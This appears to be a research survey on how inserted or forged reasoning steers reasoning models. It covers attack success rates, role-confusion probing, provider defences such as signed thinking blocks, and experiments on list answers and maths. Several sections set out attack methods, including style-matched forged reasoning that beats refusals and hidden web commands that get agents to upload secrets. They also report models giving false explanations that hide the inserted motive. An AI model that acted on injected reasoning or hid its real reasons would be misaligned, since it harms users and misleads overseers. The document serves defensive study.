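# Inserted reasoning prefixes in reasoning models: how they steer answers and whether warnings help

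## Reasoning models, the thinking block and prompt injection

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. The design is now so standard that Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists several current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on which developers cannot turn thinking off. Writing out the steps helps with hard problems because the answer builds on them, but this dependence is also a weakness. An inserted reasoning prefix is text that the model did not write, placed at the start of its thinking. The model tends to continue from it, which can change the final answer.

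The easiest defence to add is a warning that some text may be wrong, altered or untrusted. Whether a warning helps depends a good deal on how these models produce text.

### One token at a time

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this step thousands of times produces an essay or a proof, and at each step the sequence so far is the model's only input.

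Chatbots work the same way, although the interface hides it. The company Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Its *Chat templates* explains that software flattens the list of messages into a single sequence, adds special tokens to show where each message starts and who is speaking, and gives the result to the model to continue. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

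*Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaced only the first token of a model's reasoning. Swapping a token that usually opens long reasoning for one that usually opens short reasoning shortened what followed, and the reverse swap lengthened it. The effect persisted when the text in between was held fixed, which shows that later steps respond directly to the first token. The shortened runs still answered most questions correctly, though somewhat less often than the originals, so this is mainly evidence about length.

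### The thinking block

The thinking block is the marked-off part of the output that holds the model's reasoning. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives a notation for it, which needs only a small change to show the element of chance. Let x be the input, meaning everything that comes before the model starts to write. The model first produces reasoning tokens r₁ to rₖ, and then answer tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

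rᵢ ~ P( · | x, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

yⱼ ~ P( · | x, r₁, …, rₖ, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The sign ~ means "drawn from", and the bar means "given". So each reasoning token depends on the input and the earlier reasoning, and each answer token depends on the input, all of the reasoning and the answer so far. P is the same model in both lines.

Neither line has a term for who wrote the earlier tokens. If an outsider writes the first few reasoning tokens and the model continues from there, the probabilities for the next token are the same as if the model had produced those tokens itself. Any evidence of the outsider must be in the text, which may differ from what the model would have written or contradict the question.

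Reasoning models learn how to use the thinking block during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how R1-Zero, a version of R1, learned to reason using only reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The developers used a fixed template that instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for keeping the reasoning inside its tags, and placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This scheme rewards a model for building on its reasoning whenever that leads to correct answers. It gives the model little opportunity to learn to check where the reasoning came from, because R1-Zero wrote all of it during this training.

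Other developers mark the block differently. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) specifies an "analysis" channel for reasoning and a "final" channel for the answer. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for 2 + 2, the analysis channel contains a remark that this is simple arithmetic, and the final channel contains 4. Software normally discards the analysis after the final answer. But when the model stops halfway to call a tool, such as a weather service, the software has to pass the earlier reasoning back in so that the model can continue from it. Part of a thinking block may therefore reach the model as input even in ordinary use.

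*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) tested whether it matters who wrote the thinking, using an image generator that writes a think block before it draws. The researchers replaced the model's own reasoning with different texts and scored the images on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts call for background knowledge. The generator scored 0.88 with no reasoning and 0.83 with meaningless filler of the usual length. It scored 1.27 with its own 131-word reasoning and 1.24 with a single sentence from a separate model that had never seen the generator, a difference within the margin of error. With the benchmark's own 37-word reference description, it scored 1.51. The score depended on the content of the block, with no effect of its origin that the researchers could measure. An image generator differs considerably from a model that solves problems in text, so the result is suggestive at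 most for text models, but it is what one would expect from the notation.

### Role tags and prefill

Because a model receives everything as one sequence, it needs a way to distinguish an order from the system's owner from a sentence on a random web page. Role tags mark whether text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what developers intend each tag to convey. A user tag marks outside text that needs a response but may be hostile. A tool tag marks outside content that the model should use but never obey. A think tag marks the model's own reasoning, which it should trust and act on.

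Tags also determine which instructions take priority. When instructions conflict, gpt-oss should follow OpenAI's order, which from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The model's own output is second to last, but this gives limited protection against inserted reasoning, because reasoning seldom takes the form of an instruction. A false intermediate result in a thinking block doesn't conflict with any instruction, so the ranking doesn't apply to it.

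Prefill means supplying the first part of a model's output, or the interface feature that allows this. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against prefill misuse, formally defines it as fixing the first k tokens of the response, after which the model generates freely. Most uses are harmless. For example, a developer who wants machine-readable output can supply the opening bracket and let the model fill in the rest.

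The effect of prefilling a reasoning model's output depends on whether the developer prefills the answer or the reasoning. In Hugging Face's software, prefilling the answer closes the thinking block before generation starts, so the model cannot add reasoning there. Prefilling the reasoning leaves the block open, and the model continues reasoning from the supplied words. A few hosted services also allow this. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, for example, has a test feature that accepts supplied text for both the reasoning and the answer. According to an older Anthropic page, prefill could not be used with extended thinking, and since the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's interface has rejected any request that prefills the model's latest turn. Because of such restrictions, most direct evidence on inserted reasoning comes from open-weight models.

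Developers can also insert reasoning prefixes for benign purposes. In a technique called *Thinking Intervention*, the developer adds a helpful first-person reminder, for instance to respect a length limit or a format. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow checkable instructions, this raised accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points in four open-weight models from early 2025, namely three sizes of R1-Qwen (smaller models distilled from R1) and QwQ-32B. Placing the text at the beginning of the reasoning worked better than placing it at the end or at turning points within it.

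The same opening can also be used for less helpful purposes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes how researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 (the May 2025 version, 0528) a neutral request for a list and inserted a first-person resolution to leave out Abraham Lincoln into its thinking block. The model continued in the same voice, described the exclusion as its own decision and planned a list without Lincoln. The inserted text had used the phrase "my own decision", so the model's repetition of it is little evidence of any inner sense of authorship, but it does show how smoothly a model can continue inserted reasoning.

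### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which text from an untrusted source changes what a model does. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the system's main user types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, a third party who does not interact with the application plants text in a web page, document or other resource that the system later takes in. The user is often the victim in this form. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise a page, and hidden text on the page directs the assistant to send the user's files elsewhere.

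NIST traces much of the problem to a design flaw in which data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs input data as a command. Role tags are meant to separate data from instructions within that channel, but they work only to the extent that the model has learned to follow them.

Forged reasoning is a form of prompt injection in which text in a user message, document or tool result imitates the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested it on six OpenAI models from 2025: two gpt-oss models, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the models complied with at most 4% of the plain requests. With forged reasoning added, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time on average.

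Forged reasoning and an inserted reasoning prefix can contain the same words, but they appear in different places and allow different defenses. Forged reasoning appears between user or tool tags, so a model that strictly followed the tags could dismiss it without evaluating its claims. An inserted prefix appears inside the thinking block, where the tags mark it as the model's own reasoning, so the model can detect it only by its content or style. The two also require different access. Anyone who can send a message or publish a web page can attempt a forgery, but inserting a prefix requires some control over the model's output or over the software that stores and returns it. A warning that works against one therefore still needs to be tested against the other.

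### Measuring what a warning restores

Studies of warnings report their results in many forms, and a common scale helps to compare them. Three accuracies are enough, all for the same model on the same questions. A0 is the normal accuracy, with no insertion and no warning. Ai is the accuracy after insertion. Aw is the accuracy with both the insertion and a warning. The recovery share is the part of the lost accuracy that the warning wins back:

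recovery share = (Aw − Ai) / (A0 − Ai)

In a hypothetical example, a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, an inserted prefix lowers this to 30%, and a warning raises it to 50%. The prefix lowered accuracy by 50 points and the warning restored 20 of them, so the recovery share is 20/50, or 0.4. A share of 0 means the warning had no effect, and a share of 1 means it restored all the lost accuracy. The share is negative if the warning lowers accuracy further.

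The recovery share is unreliable when the insertion did little harm. If accuracy fell only from 80% to 77%, a chance fluctuation of 1.5 points changes the recovery share by 0.5. The recovery share also doesn't show the size of the original loss, so the underlying accuracies belong next to it. For studies that count successful attacks instead of correct answers, the rate at which the model resists can replace accuracy.

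Resistance here means that the final answer does not follow the inserted text. Detection means that the model, when asked, identifies text as altered or not its own. Either can occur without the other. A model might flag a passage as foreign and still give the answer it leads to, or solve the problem correctly from scratch without mentioning the passage.

A recovery share covers only cases in which the reasoning was altered. A model that responded to every warning by discarding all earlier reasoning could score very well on it but be unhelpful when the reasoning was unaltered. Warnings should therefore also be tested on unaltered reasoning, where they can do harm. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) includes a similar check in its main detection test by leaving some of the reasoning as the model wrote it, so a model that always reported tampering would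 be wrong on those cases.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* shows the side effect, though it is small. The paper uses SEP, a benchmark that hides an unrelated low-priority instruction in the data for a task. With a reminder added to the prompt, R1-Qwen-32B ignored 46.2% of the hidden instructions, up from 34.8%, while R1-Qwen-7B stayed at 57.6%. On the main task, scored separately with no hidden instruction present, the reminder lowered all four models' scores by 0.24 to 0.60 points. Differences that small could be partly chance, though all four are in the same direction.

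When insertions are rare, a warning that helps a lot on altered reasoning can still lower average accuracy if it does slight harm on unaltered reasoning. Suppose, in the invented example, that the warning lowers accuracy on unaltered reasoning from 80% to 77%. It gains 20 points on altered cases and loses 3 on the rest, so average accuracy improves only if more than about 13% of cases are altered. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If following an inserted thought means leaking a password, while the harm on unaltered cases is a few arithmetic mistakes, the warning may be worth having even when far fewer cases are altered.

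## How outside text comes to be read as the model's own reasoning

Whoever runs an open-weight model has complete control over its reasoning, because their software builds the text that the model continues. Common tools make it easy to write into the thinking block. For llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models locally, the contributor matteoserva (2025) wrote a change that lets users prefill either the answer or the reasoning before it. ServeurpersoCom (2026) later made the program's Continue button work for reasoning models. If a user stops a model while it is reasoning, the software now saves the partial reasoning and later resumes inside the thinking block. The saved reasoning is ordinary text, so if anyone edits it in the meantime, the model continues from the edited version. People who use an open-weight model through someone else's service usually can't tell whether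 its reasoning was edited.

A customer of a hosted model can do the same only if the provider's interface allows it. DeepSeek's test feature accepts supplied reasoning, which gives customers much of an operator's power over the thinking block. These customers are usually developers building applications, not the people who use those applications.

A third party can normally add text only between user or tool tags, but a badly built application can let them add it elsewhere. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, warns developers that if a chat application passes on user input without cleaning it, a malicious user might slip in data formatted as a reasoning block. Without such a flaw, a third party has to rely on forged reasoning placed between the user or tool tags.

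### Style and role tags

Ye and colleagues attribute the success of forged reasoning to what they call role confusion. They argue that a model infers who wrote a passage largely from how it sounds, and much less from the role tags around it. Text that sounds like the model's reasoning then gets the trust that developers meant for the thinking block.

The success rate on harmful requests averaged about 60% but varied widely between models. Forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time against both gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% of the time against the three GPT-5 models. The researchers also tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Each agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command worked at most 2% of the time when it was written as an ordinary user's instruction, except on gpt-oss-20b,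 where it worked 26% of the time. When the researchers added forged reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70% on every model they tested this way.

The forgeries probably owed little of their success to good arguments. To test this, the researchers replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones that had no bearing on whether the request was acceptable. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones. If success had depended on the quality of the argument, the absurd versions should have failed far more often.

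In another control, a separate language model rewrote each forgery to keep its meaning but remove the vocabulary and sentence structure typical of the target model's reasoning. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, and the drop was consistent across the models. This is the best behavioural evidence for the role-confusion account. Rewriting may also change how direct or confident a passage sounds, so "style" here covers a fairly broad set of features, but the argument's content alone clearly wasn't enough to make the attack work.

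### Measuring role confusion inside the model

A model's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it mistakes forged reasoning for its own or detects that the text came from outside and follows it anyway. Ye and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by examining the model's internal state.

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers to predict some property of the token. The probes in this study predict which of five roles the token belongs to: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool.

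Training such a probe on ordinary conversations would not work well, because tags and style nearly always agree there. Text in user tags sounds like a user, and text in think tags sounds like reasoning, so the probe could learn either one. The researchers instead took ordinary web text, 1,250 passages for each model, and wrapped identical passages in each of the five kinds of tag. Since the content was the same every time, the probe could learn only the trace that the tags leave in the hidden state. They then defined a score they call CoTness, after "chain of thought", another name for written-out reasoning:

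CoTness(t) = P(CoT | hₜ)

Here t is a token and hₜ is its hidden state. CoTness is the probe's estimate of the probability that the model represents the token as its own reasoning. Userness and Toolness are the equivalent scores for user text and tool output.

The researchers first applied the probes to gpt-oss-20b as it processed a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, reasoning tokens averaged 85% CoTness, user tokens 3% and the assistant's replies 5%. They then deleted all the tags, which should have removed the only signal the probes had learned to detect, but the reasoning still scored 83%. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. The reasoning scored 85% CoTness and 2% Userness, so the incorrect tags had almost no effect on how the model represented the reasoning.

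This is one conversation in one model, but a larger test on 200 real conversations and four open models (the two gpt-oss models, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B) gave a similar result for user text. When the researchers put users' messages inside tool tags, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%. The same mismatch occurs when an agent reads a web page containing a command written the way a user would write it.

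For the attacks on harmful requests, the average scores were:

| Text | Average CoTness |
|---|---|
| The model's genuine reasoning | 68% |
| Forged reasoning in a user message | 79% |
| The same forgery with the style removed | 29% |

The forgeries scored higher than genuine reasoning. Ye and colleagues describe them as a caricature of reasoning, which seems a reasonable explanation, since a forgery can pack typical phrases more densely than genuine reasoning does. After the rewrite, the same text scored 63% on Userness, so the model now represented it mostly as user text.

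CoTness, measured before the model had generated any tokens, also predicted which attacks would succeed. When the researchers sorted 626 attempts by the CoTness of the injected text, 9% succeeded in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. Some of this difference reflects the earlier result, because the 626 attempts include both the original forgeries and the rewritten ones, which already differed greatly in CoTness and success rate.

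A second test is less open to that objection. The researchers kept one command fixed, embedded it in web pages with 212 different framings, and measured only the Userness of the command itself. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. The relationship also held among framings that all attributed the command to the user, so it doesn't just reflect whether a framing made that claim.

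The same test shows that attackers can control cues other than style. Framings that stated in plain text that the command came from the user made up 24% of those tested but all of the top 5% by Userness. A written claim about who is speaking can therefore have much the same internal effect as a real tag.

Probes require access to a model's hidden states, so the internal measurements come from open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, while the evidence on o4-mini and GPT-5 is purely behavioural. A probe can also find information that the model makes little use of. The link with attack success makes that less likely here but doesn't rule it out. Tags also have some effect, since the probes could learn from them only because they leave some trace in neutral text. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) studied two open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and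 GLM-5.2, as agents. They found that text in the style of the target's own reasoning sometimes worked where the same aim in an ordinary user's voice never did, though adding think tags often made a large difference too.

Role confusion matters less for an inserted reasoning prefix, because the prefix is already tagged as the model's reasoning. If it also imitates the model's style, the tag and the style both suggest that the model wrote it. A prefix in an obviously foreign style might carry less authority, but Ye and colleagues didn't test this, because all their forgeries sat outside the thinking block.

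### Refusing prefill and checking returned reasoning

A provider can block the most direct route by refusing prefill, as Anthropic now does. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker because it comes from a customer rather than official policy. In the forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, one user reports that OpenAI's interface always starts a new assistant message and won't continue a partial one. DeepSeek is the exception among these companies because its test feature allows prefill.

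Refusing prefill doesn't solve the whole problem, because a model still needs its earlier reasoning after a tool call. Many interfaces don't store the conversation, so the customer's software sends the history back with each request. If the provider accepted the reasoning in that history as plain text, a customer could rewrite it before sending it.

Providers deal with this by encrypting the reasoning. The customer receives a block of data that only the provider can read, and returns it unchanged. The blocks the cryptographer examined appeared to use authenticated encryption, which hides the content and lets the server detect any alteration.

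Anthropic's current documentation page *Thinking* describes a signature field that holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Any readable text beside it is only a summary written by a different model. On many current models the readable field is empty by default, and the server ignores anything a customer types into it because it reconstructs the reasoning from the signature. Customers also can't edit, reorder or partly remove the run of thinking blocks in the latest assistant message. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists the errors caused by invalid changes, including one for a shortened, altered or emptied signature.

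OpenAI offers encrypted reasoning tokens to customers who manage the conversation history themselves, for example because their organisation doesn't allow OpenAI to retain data. For safety, OpenAI shows users only a summary of the reasoning, according to its guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which uses o3 and o4-mini as examples.

Google's checks are narrower. Google's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted representations of the model's reasoning for the Gemini interface. Gemini 3 models require these signatures for function calls (requests to use a tool) in the current turn, and a missing signature causes an error. The interface doesn't validate earlier turns, and signatures are optional for ordinary text replies. Google also documents a setting that skips validation, which it strongly discourages but offers for cases such as moving a conversation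 from another model. This setting lets a customer add a function call the model never made to the model's own history, but unlike prefill, it doesn't let the customer write readable reasoning.

In the Google Cloud version of its *Thought signatures* page, Google compares the signature to a "save state" that lets the model resume after a tool returns its result. Google warns that skipping validation will hurt performance. It thus presents signatures mainly as a way to keep the model's reasoning continuous, and it would be a mistake to assume that they also fully prevent tampering.

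### Genuine reasoning in the wrong conversation

Encryption can show that a provider's model wrote a reasoning block without showing that the block belongs in the current conversation. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes tests of this on OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces in May 2026. Both interfaces rejected every altered block but accepted unaltered blocks moved to a different session, or even to a different customer's account. OpenAI's interface also accepted unaltered blocks moved between models.

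Acceptance alone doesn't show that the model used the transplanted reasoning, and most of the time the cryptographer saw no effect. But in one test with GPT-5.5, a number from the model's reasoning in one session appeared in its answer in another, on a different account, though the user hadn't asked for it. This resembles an inserted prefix, but the attacker can't write the words directly and must first get a model to produce them in its reasoning. Attempts to extract more sensitive material this way mostly failed. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the findings, and Anthropic saw no security implications in them.

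Anthropic has since restricted such transfers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on newer models it ties each thinking block to the system prompt, tools and messages that came before it. If any of these changes, the request can fail, or the developer can choose to have the interface drop the affected blocks. Anthropic also limits which models can read a block and, for some models, ties the block to the account that produced it or a linked one.

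According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, the check on earlier conversation applies to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Its stated purpose is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's reasoning without permission. A user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt the block and print its contents. Anthropic does not give prompt injection as the reason for the check, so protection against misplaced reasoning is partly a side benefit.

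### What the checks cannot stop

All of these measures protect the thinking block and the model's side of the conversation. Forged reasoning arrives in a user message, a document or a tool result, where outside text is supposed to appear. Providers don't expect a signature on that text, so signature checks can't catch the forgery. Ye and colleagues often succeeded with forged reasoning against o4-mini and GPT-5, even though OpenAI hides these models' raw reasoning from customers, which may make it harder to imitate.

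Anthropic advises developers to put files that a user wouldn't expect Claude to trust only in tool results. This is sensible because it gives the text the correct tag, but it helps only to the extent that the model relies on that tag. In the four open models with probes, style mostly outweighed the tag. The forgery experiments tested six other models and not Claude, so they don't show how well Claude does here. Developers can also put delimiters or other markings around untrusted text, but these too depend on the model giving them more weight than the style of the text inside.

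Encryption can preserve the effects of an injection. If a model reads a poisoned document and adopts its false claim while thinking, the provider encrypts that reasoning as usual, because the model did write it, and the block later passes every check. For this reason, Anthropic tells developers who remove injected text from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the place where the text first appeared. On models that check the earlier conversation, the edit invalidates those later blocks, so contaminated reasoning can't easily survive the clean-up. Claude also loses any useful reasoning in those blocks, and none of this helps until someone notices the injection.

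A provider could instead train its models to distrust forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that still can't tell roles apart would then have to distrust everything that sounds like reasoning, including its own, and would lose some of the benefit of thinking before it answers. They did not measure this effect, and a model might learn to distrust only reasoning that appears between user or tool tags. That would require the tags to influence the model's internal representation of the text much more strongly than they did in the probed models.

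## How an inserted thought carries through to the answer

A model may ignore a sentence inserted into its thinking block, reject it or build on it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, the source of the earlier Lincoln example, measured how often three open-weight models built on inserted sentences.

### The list experiment

The researchers wrote 50 requests for a list of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century or the most famous beverage companies. The choices are matters of opinion, but each request had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein or Coca-Cola. The researchers inserted a first-person thought that the model should leave that item out, with either an extreme or a plausible reason. The extreme reason was always hatred of humans. The plausible reasons were exaggerated but ordinary criticisms, for example of the sugar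 in Coca-Cola.

They tested DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B, all from 2025. For each request, they collected 100 answers per model with no insertion, 100 with the extreme reason and 100 with the plausible one, for a total of 45,000 answers. The table shows how often the expected item was still in the list.

| Model | No insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
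| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

R1 resisted the inserted thoughts more than the Qwen models did, but its resistance varied widely across the 50 requests. It nearly always dropped some items and usually kept others, and its rates had a standard deviation of more than 30 points.

The plausibility of the reason mattered surprisingly little. R1 and Qwen3-8B dropped the item more often for the extreme reason than for the plausible ones, and Qwen3-235B showed almost no difference. The plausible reasons should have worked better if the models had weighed them. The angry tone of the extreme thought doesn't explain the result, because a calmer version with the same motive worked about as well (the item stayed in 28.1%, 7.4% and 8.3% of lists). All the versions conclude that the item should go, and this conclusion probably accounts for most of the effect. Similarly,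 in the earlier experiments on forged reasoning, absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones.

A published R1 transcript shows how the inserted thought reaches the answer. R1 starts its thinking by restating the request and naming five candidates, with Einstein first. After the inserted thought, it looks for a replacement for Einstein, considers Curie, Bohr, Fermi, Feynman and Turing, checks that they cover several fields and settles on them as the final list. The answer gives the same five names with a justification for each and lists Einstein among the honourable mentions. The thinking block already held a finished list without Einstein when the answer began, so R1 only had to copy it. The experiment didn't measure how much of the effect comes through such intermediate steps and how much comes directly from the inserted sentence.

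The effect doesn't depend on a lack of room in the list. In a smaller test with ten requests, the item appeared in 12% of five-item lists and 27% of eight-item lists after the extreme thought, compared with 35% and 48% after the plausible thought.

Leaving a name off a list is harmless, which limits how far these results extend. In a September 2026 test of three models, inserted reasoning alone almost never overcame a refusal.

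### Whose decision it was

The Lincoln example comes from a case study that put the same text in three different places. R1 left Lincoln out of its list of important presidents every time, but it attributed the decision differently:

- **In the user's message:** R1's thinking treated the exclusion as the user's wish, although the text explicitly denied this. When the researchers asked about Lincoln, R1 replied that the user had told it to leave him out.
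- **In the system prompt:** R1's thinking attributed the exclusion to "the assistant's think section". When asked, R1 didn't mention this and claimed to have chosen presidents who changed the country's borders or government.
- **In the thinking block:** As described earlier, R1 treated the exclusion as its own decision. When asked, it again gave an unrelated explanation about the themes of the list.

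The inserted text contained the words "my own decision" in all three cases, but R1 adopted them as its own only when the text was in the thinking block. This is better evidence than the single example because only the location of the text changed, though it still comes from one request to one model.

After the list experiment, the researchers asked the model a similar question on a much larger scale, this time about why it hadn't mentioned the missing item. A separate model, gpt-oss-20b, judged whether each reply gave the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. Its verdict matched the majority of three human raters for 93.6% of 500 sampled replies.

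As a control, the researchers also inserted thoughts that excluded an item for an obvious factual reason. For example, Newton doesn't belong among 20th-century scientists because he lived much earlier. The table shows how often the models disclosed each kind of reason.

| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason | Obvious factual reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% | 98.7% |
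| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% | 95.2% |

These figures mean different things depending on whether the model still had its earlier thinking in context when it replied. If the software had discarded that thinking, as it normally does after a final answer, the model would have had no record of the inserted reason, and a false explanation would have been a guess rather than concealment.

In the published transcripts, the model could still see its earlier thinking when it answered the follow-up question. In one, R1 wrote in its reasoning that it had excluded Einstein out of resentment toward humanity, then concluded that it couldn't reveal this. R1 could hardly have come up with that motive without seeing the earlier thinking. In another, the model told the user that its private thinking contained an irrational instruction to avoid Einstein. These transcripts are direct evidence for only a few runs,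 but Qwen3-235B's 70.9% result suggests that the earlier thinking was also visible in many more, because the plausible reasons were specific to each item. The control can't show this, since a model could explain Newton's absence from his dates alone.

It is also unclear which answers the percentages cover. The researchers say in one place that they asked the question only when the item was missing, but in another that they asked it after all 30,000 altered runs. If they always asked, many of R1's replies were to a question with a false premise, because R1 had often kept the item. Counting only answers that omitted the item, its disclosure rate could then be as high as 63% for plausible reasons but would rise only to about 7% for extreme ones, so the large gap would remain.

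One possible explanation for the gap is that safety training discourages models from repeating hateful language. To test this, the researchers replaced the hatred with a wish to deceive people. Disclosure hardly changed, at 4.7% for R1, 19.6% for Qwen3-235B and 2.8% for Qwen3-8B. This rules out hateful language as the cause, but training might still make models reluctant to admit to bad motives in general. In the transcripts, a system prompt also told R1 that its thinking was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission, which gave R1 some reason not to disclose its motive.

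The researchers also found a difference in Qwen3-8B's hidden state before it began its reply. They measured the hidden state along a direction associated with sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The average was +0.25 before replies that hid the inserted reason and −0.29 before replies that disclosed it. But Qwen3-8B disclosed the extreme reason only about 1% of the time, so the second average probably comes from around 50 replies.

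A model's own explanation of its answer is an unreliable way to detect inserted reasoning, especially when the real reason would look bad. Reading the thinking block would have worked much better in these cases, because it contained the inserted thought in plain words.

### The opening of the reasoning

The thoughts in the list experiment told the model what to do. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) showed that text can also derail a model without containing any instruction. Li and Goyal tested 15 open-weight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 200 mathematics problems that every model had solved eight times out of eight. They cut off each model's correct reasoning partway through, added the beginning of the same model's reasoning about an unrelated problem, and let the model continue.

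Because the models normally solved all these problems, their accuracy after the insertion measures how often they returned to the right problem. Accuracy averaged 74.9%, but ranged from 29.3% for LIMO-32B to 98.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models. Ordinary ability did not predict resistance well. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average on standard mathematics benchmarks but reached only 33.4% here. In a similar test on programming problems, accuracy averaged 59.1%.

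Unrelated text lowered accuracy most when it was inserted at the very start of the reasoning, which is where a reasoning prefix always goes. Across the 15 models, accuracy averaged 55.9% when the text came first and 76.7% when it came a fifth of the way through. The difference was much larger for some models, such as R1-Qwen-32B, which scored 21.0% and 70.5%.

This is surprising because models mostly start by restating the question, which is already in the prompt. Li and Goyal suspected that the restatement keeps the later reasoning on the right problem. To test this, they repeated the experiment but kept the first paragraph of the original reasoning and inserted the unrelated text right after it. Average accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 55.9% without that paragraph. R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy rose from 21.0% to 74.5%.

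The unrelated text was the beginning of reasoning about another problem, so it probably restated that problem. Without the original opening, the only problem restated in the thinking block would then have been the wrong one, which would explain why one paragraph made such a difference. If so, a restatement of the right problem may help less against a prefix that stays on that problem but contains a subtle mistake.

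The benefit is less clear for later insertions, which left the opening paragraph in place even in the original experiment. When the unrelated text came four-fifths of the way through, average accuracy fell slightly when the opening was preserved, from 81.1% to 78.7%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it fell from 95.5% to 66.0%. The evidence for restating the question is therefore strongest for insertions at the start, where prefixes are placed.

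Li and Goyal also varied the unrelated text. Doubling its length had a modest effect, with average accuracy after an insertion at the start falling from about 37% to 33% on a broader set of problems. Text from other models was about as distracting as the model's own. AM-Thinking-32B scored 33.4% with its own text and 33.9% with text from others, and most of the other models also changed by only a few points. Style matters a great deal when forged reasoning sits in a user message, because of role confusion, but inside the thinking block it seemed to matter little which reasoning model had written the text.

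Correct reasoning doesn't carry through nearly as well when the problem is too hard for the model. In a second test, the researchers took problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and started its thinking with part of a stronger model's correct reasoning. On a shared set of mathematics problems, none of the ten models tested this way solved more than 9.2%. Sometimes a model rejected a correct answer already in the supplied reasoning and went on to a wrong one. It seems easier to divert a model from a problem it can solve than to guide it through one it can't by inserting text.

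### A stated answer

Researchers often test which parts of a piece of reasoning matter by giving a model a question with a worked solution, introducing errors into one part of the solution and measuring how far accuracy falls. They usually take a large fall as a sign that the model depends on the steps in that part. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that many of these studies instead measured how much the model relies on the stated answer. Solutions in common benchmarks end with a line stating the answer, so errors near the end change that line as well as the steps before it.

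Garcia tested this on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. With standard solutions, errors in the last third lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed only the answer line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, so most of the apparent dependence on the last steps was dependence on the answer line.

A second experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer.

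| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Wrong steps lowered accuracy by at most five points when the answer line was correct, while a wrong answer line lowered it by at least 60 points when the steps were correct. With a wrong answer line, correct steps still raised accuracy from 2% to 40% in the smaller model and from 4.7% to 35.3% in the larger one.

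Larger models were much less likely to follow a wrong answer line that contradicted correct steps. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it every time, Phi-4 (14B) 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1% of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of size a little, because Garcia gave the 7B model a more forceful version of the wrong line.

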